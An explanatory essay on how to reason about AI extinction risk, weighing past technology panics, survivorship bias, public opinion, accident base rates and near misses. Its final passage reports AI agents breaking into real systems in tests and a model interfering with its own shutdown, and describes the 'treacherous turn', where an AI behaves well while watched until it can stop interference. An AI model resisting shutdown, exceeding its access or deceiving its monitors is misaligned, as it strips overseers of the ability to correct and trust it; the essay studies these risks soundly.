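Most past panics are a poor guide to the risk of extinction because hardly anyone expected those technologies to end the world. The investor Sarah Guo said at a conference in 2024 that everything "from trains to electricity" had once seemed like the end of the world, but there is no good evidence that many people believed this about either. New Yorkers did demand safer electric cables in 1889, after an overhead wire killed a repairman named John Feeks in full view of a Manhattan street. They were afraid of electrocution, which did kill some people.

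Palladium finds no popular fear that technology would destroy civilisation until after the First World War. That leaves a short list of fears to compare with those about AI, and many of them were about famine or the collapse of civilisation, which some people would survive. Astral Codex Ten adds that predictions of mass death have sometimes come true, as with the Second World War and AIDS.

Physicists used existing evidence to assess one fear of extinction. In 2008 two men sued in Hawaii to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because they thought it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano pointed out that cosmic rays had been causing equally violent collisions on dense stars for billions of years. Those stars would have trapped any dangerous black hole and been destroyed, but astronomers can see that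 they still exist. Physicists overwhelmingly agreed that the machine was safe. AI researchers have no comparable evidence from elsewhere in the universe, and they disagree widely about the risk.

The history of such fears has another flaw. Nobody would be left to record human extinction, so historians can only find fears of it that did not come true. Suppose humanity had faced five threats, each with a 20% chance of killing everyone. It would survive all five about 33% of the time, and the survivors would look back on five false alarms. They would see the same record if each threat had carried a risk of only 0.1%.

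Philosophers disagree about whether survival is therefore worthless as evidence. John Leslie imagined a prisoner who faces a firing squad of fifty marksmen, all of whom miss. The prisoner could not have observed any other outcome, but can still reasonably suspect that the marksmen meant to miss. By the same reasoning, surviving five threats is some evidence that they were not very dangerous, but not strong evidence. The chance of surviving all five was over 99% if each carried a 0.1% risk and 33% if each carried a 20% risk, so survival favours the lower figure by only about three to one.

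This difficulty applies only to disasters that leave no survivors. Most nuclear wars would leave some, so the absence of nuclear war since 1945 is weak but usable evidence.

Public opinion is no better a guide to the risk of human extinction from AI. Most Americans say they are concerned that AI could threaten human survival, but this is evidence of danger only if fewer would be concerned were the danger negligible. They would have seen the same films and used much the same chatbots, so nearly as many might have been concerned, which would make the likelihood ratio close to 1. Fewer scientists might have issued warnings, but in that case the warnings are the useful evidence, and anyone who has already taken them into account would be counting the same evidence twice by adding the public's reaction to them.

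Smaller disasters are more informative because people survive them and can count them. Scientists can estimate the risk of an asteroid wiping out a civilisation, though nobody has seen it happen, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and know roughly how much rarer impacts become as their energy increases. AI as Normal Technology accepts this method for asteroids because they are a purely physical system, in which the same laws apply to large and small impacts.

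Freitas-Groff tried something similar with AI accidents and got a risk of about 0.1%, but called the method a poor fit. Most AI accidents so far have been mistakes by systems with limited abilities. An AI that took over the world would have to do much more than make the same mistakes on a larger scale.

Near misses can show whether each step towards a disaster is possible. AI agents have already broken into real computer systems during tests, and one model interfered with its own shutdown. The danger is more likely to be real if researchers keep finding such behaviour in more capable models, and somewhat less likely if it becomes rarer despite careful searching. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has warned of an exception, which he calls a "treacherous turn". An AI that understood it was being watched might behave well until it was powerful enough to stop people from interfering, so there might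 be no near misses to learn from.
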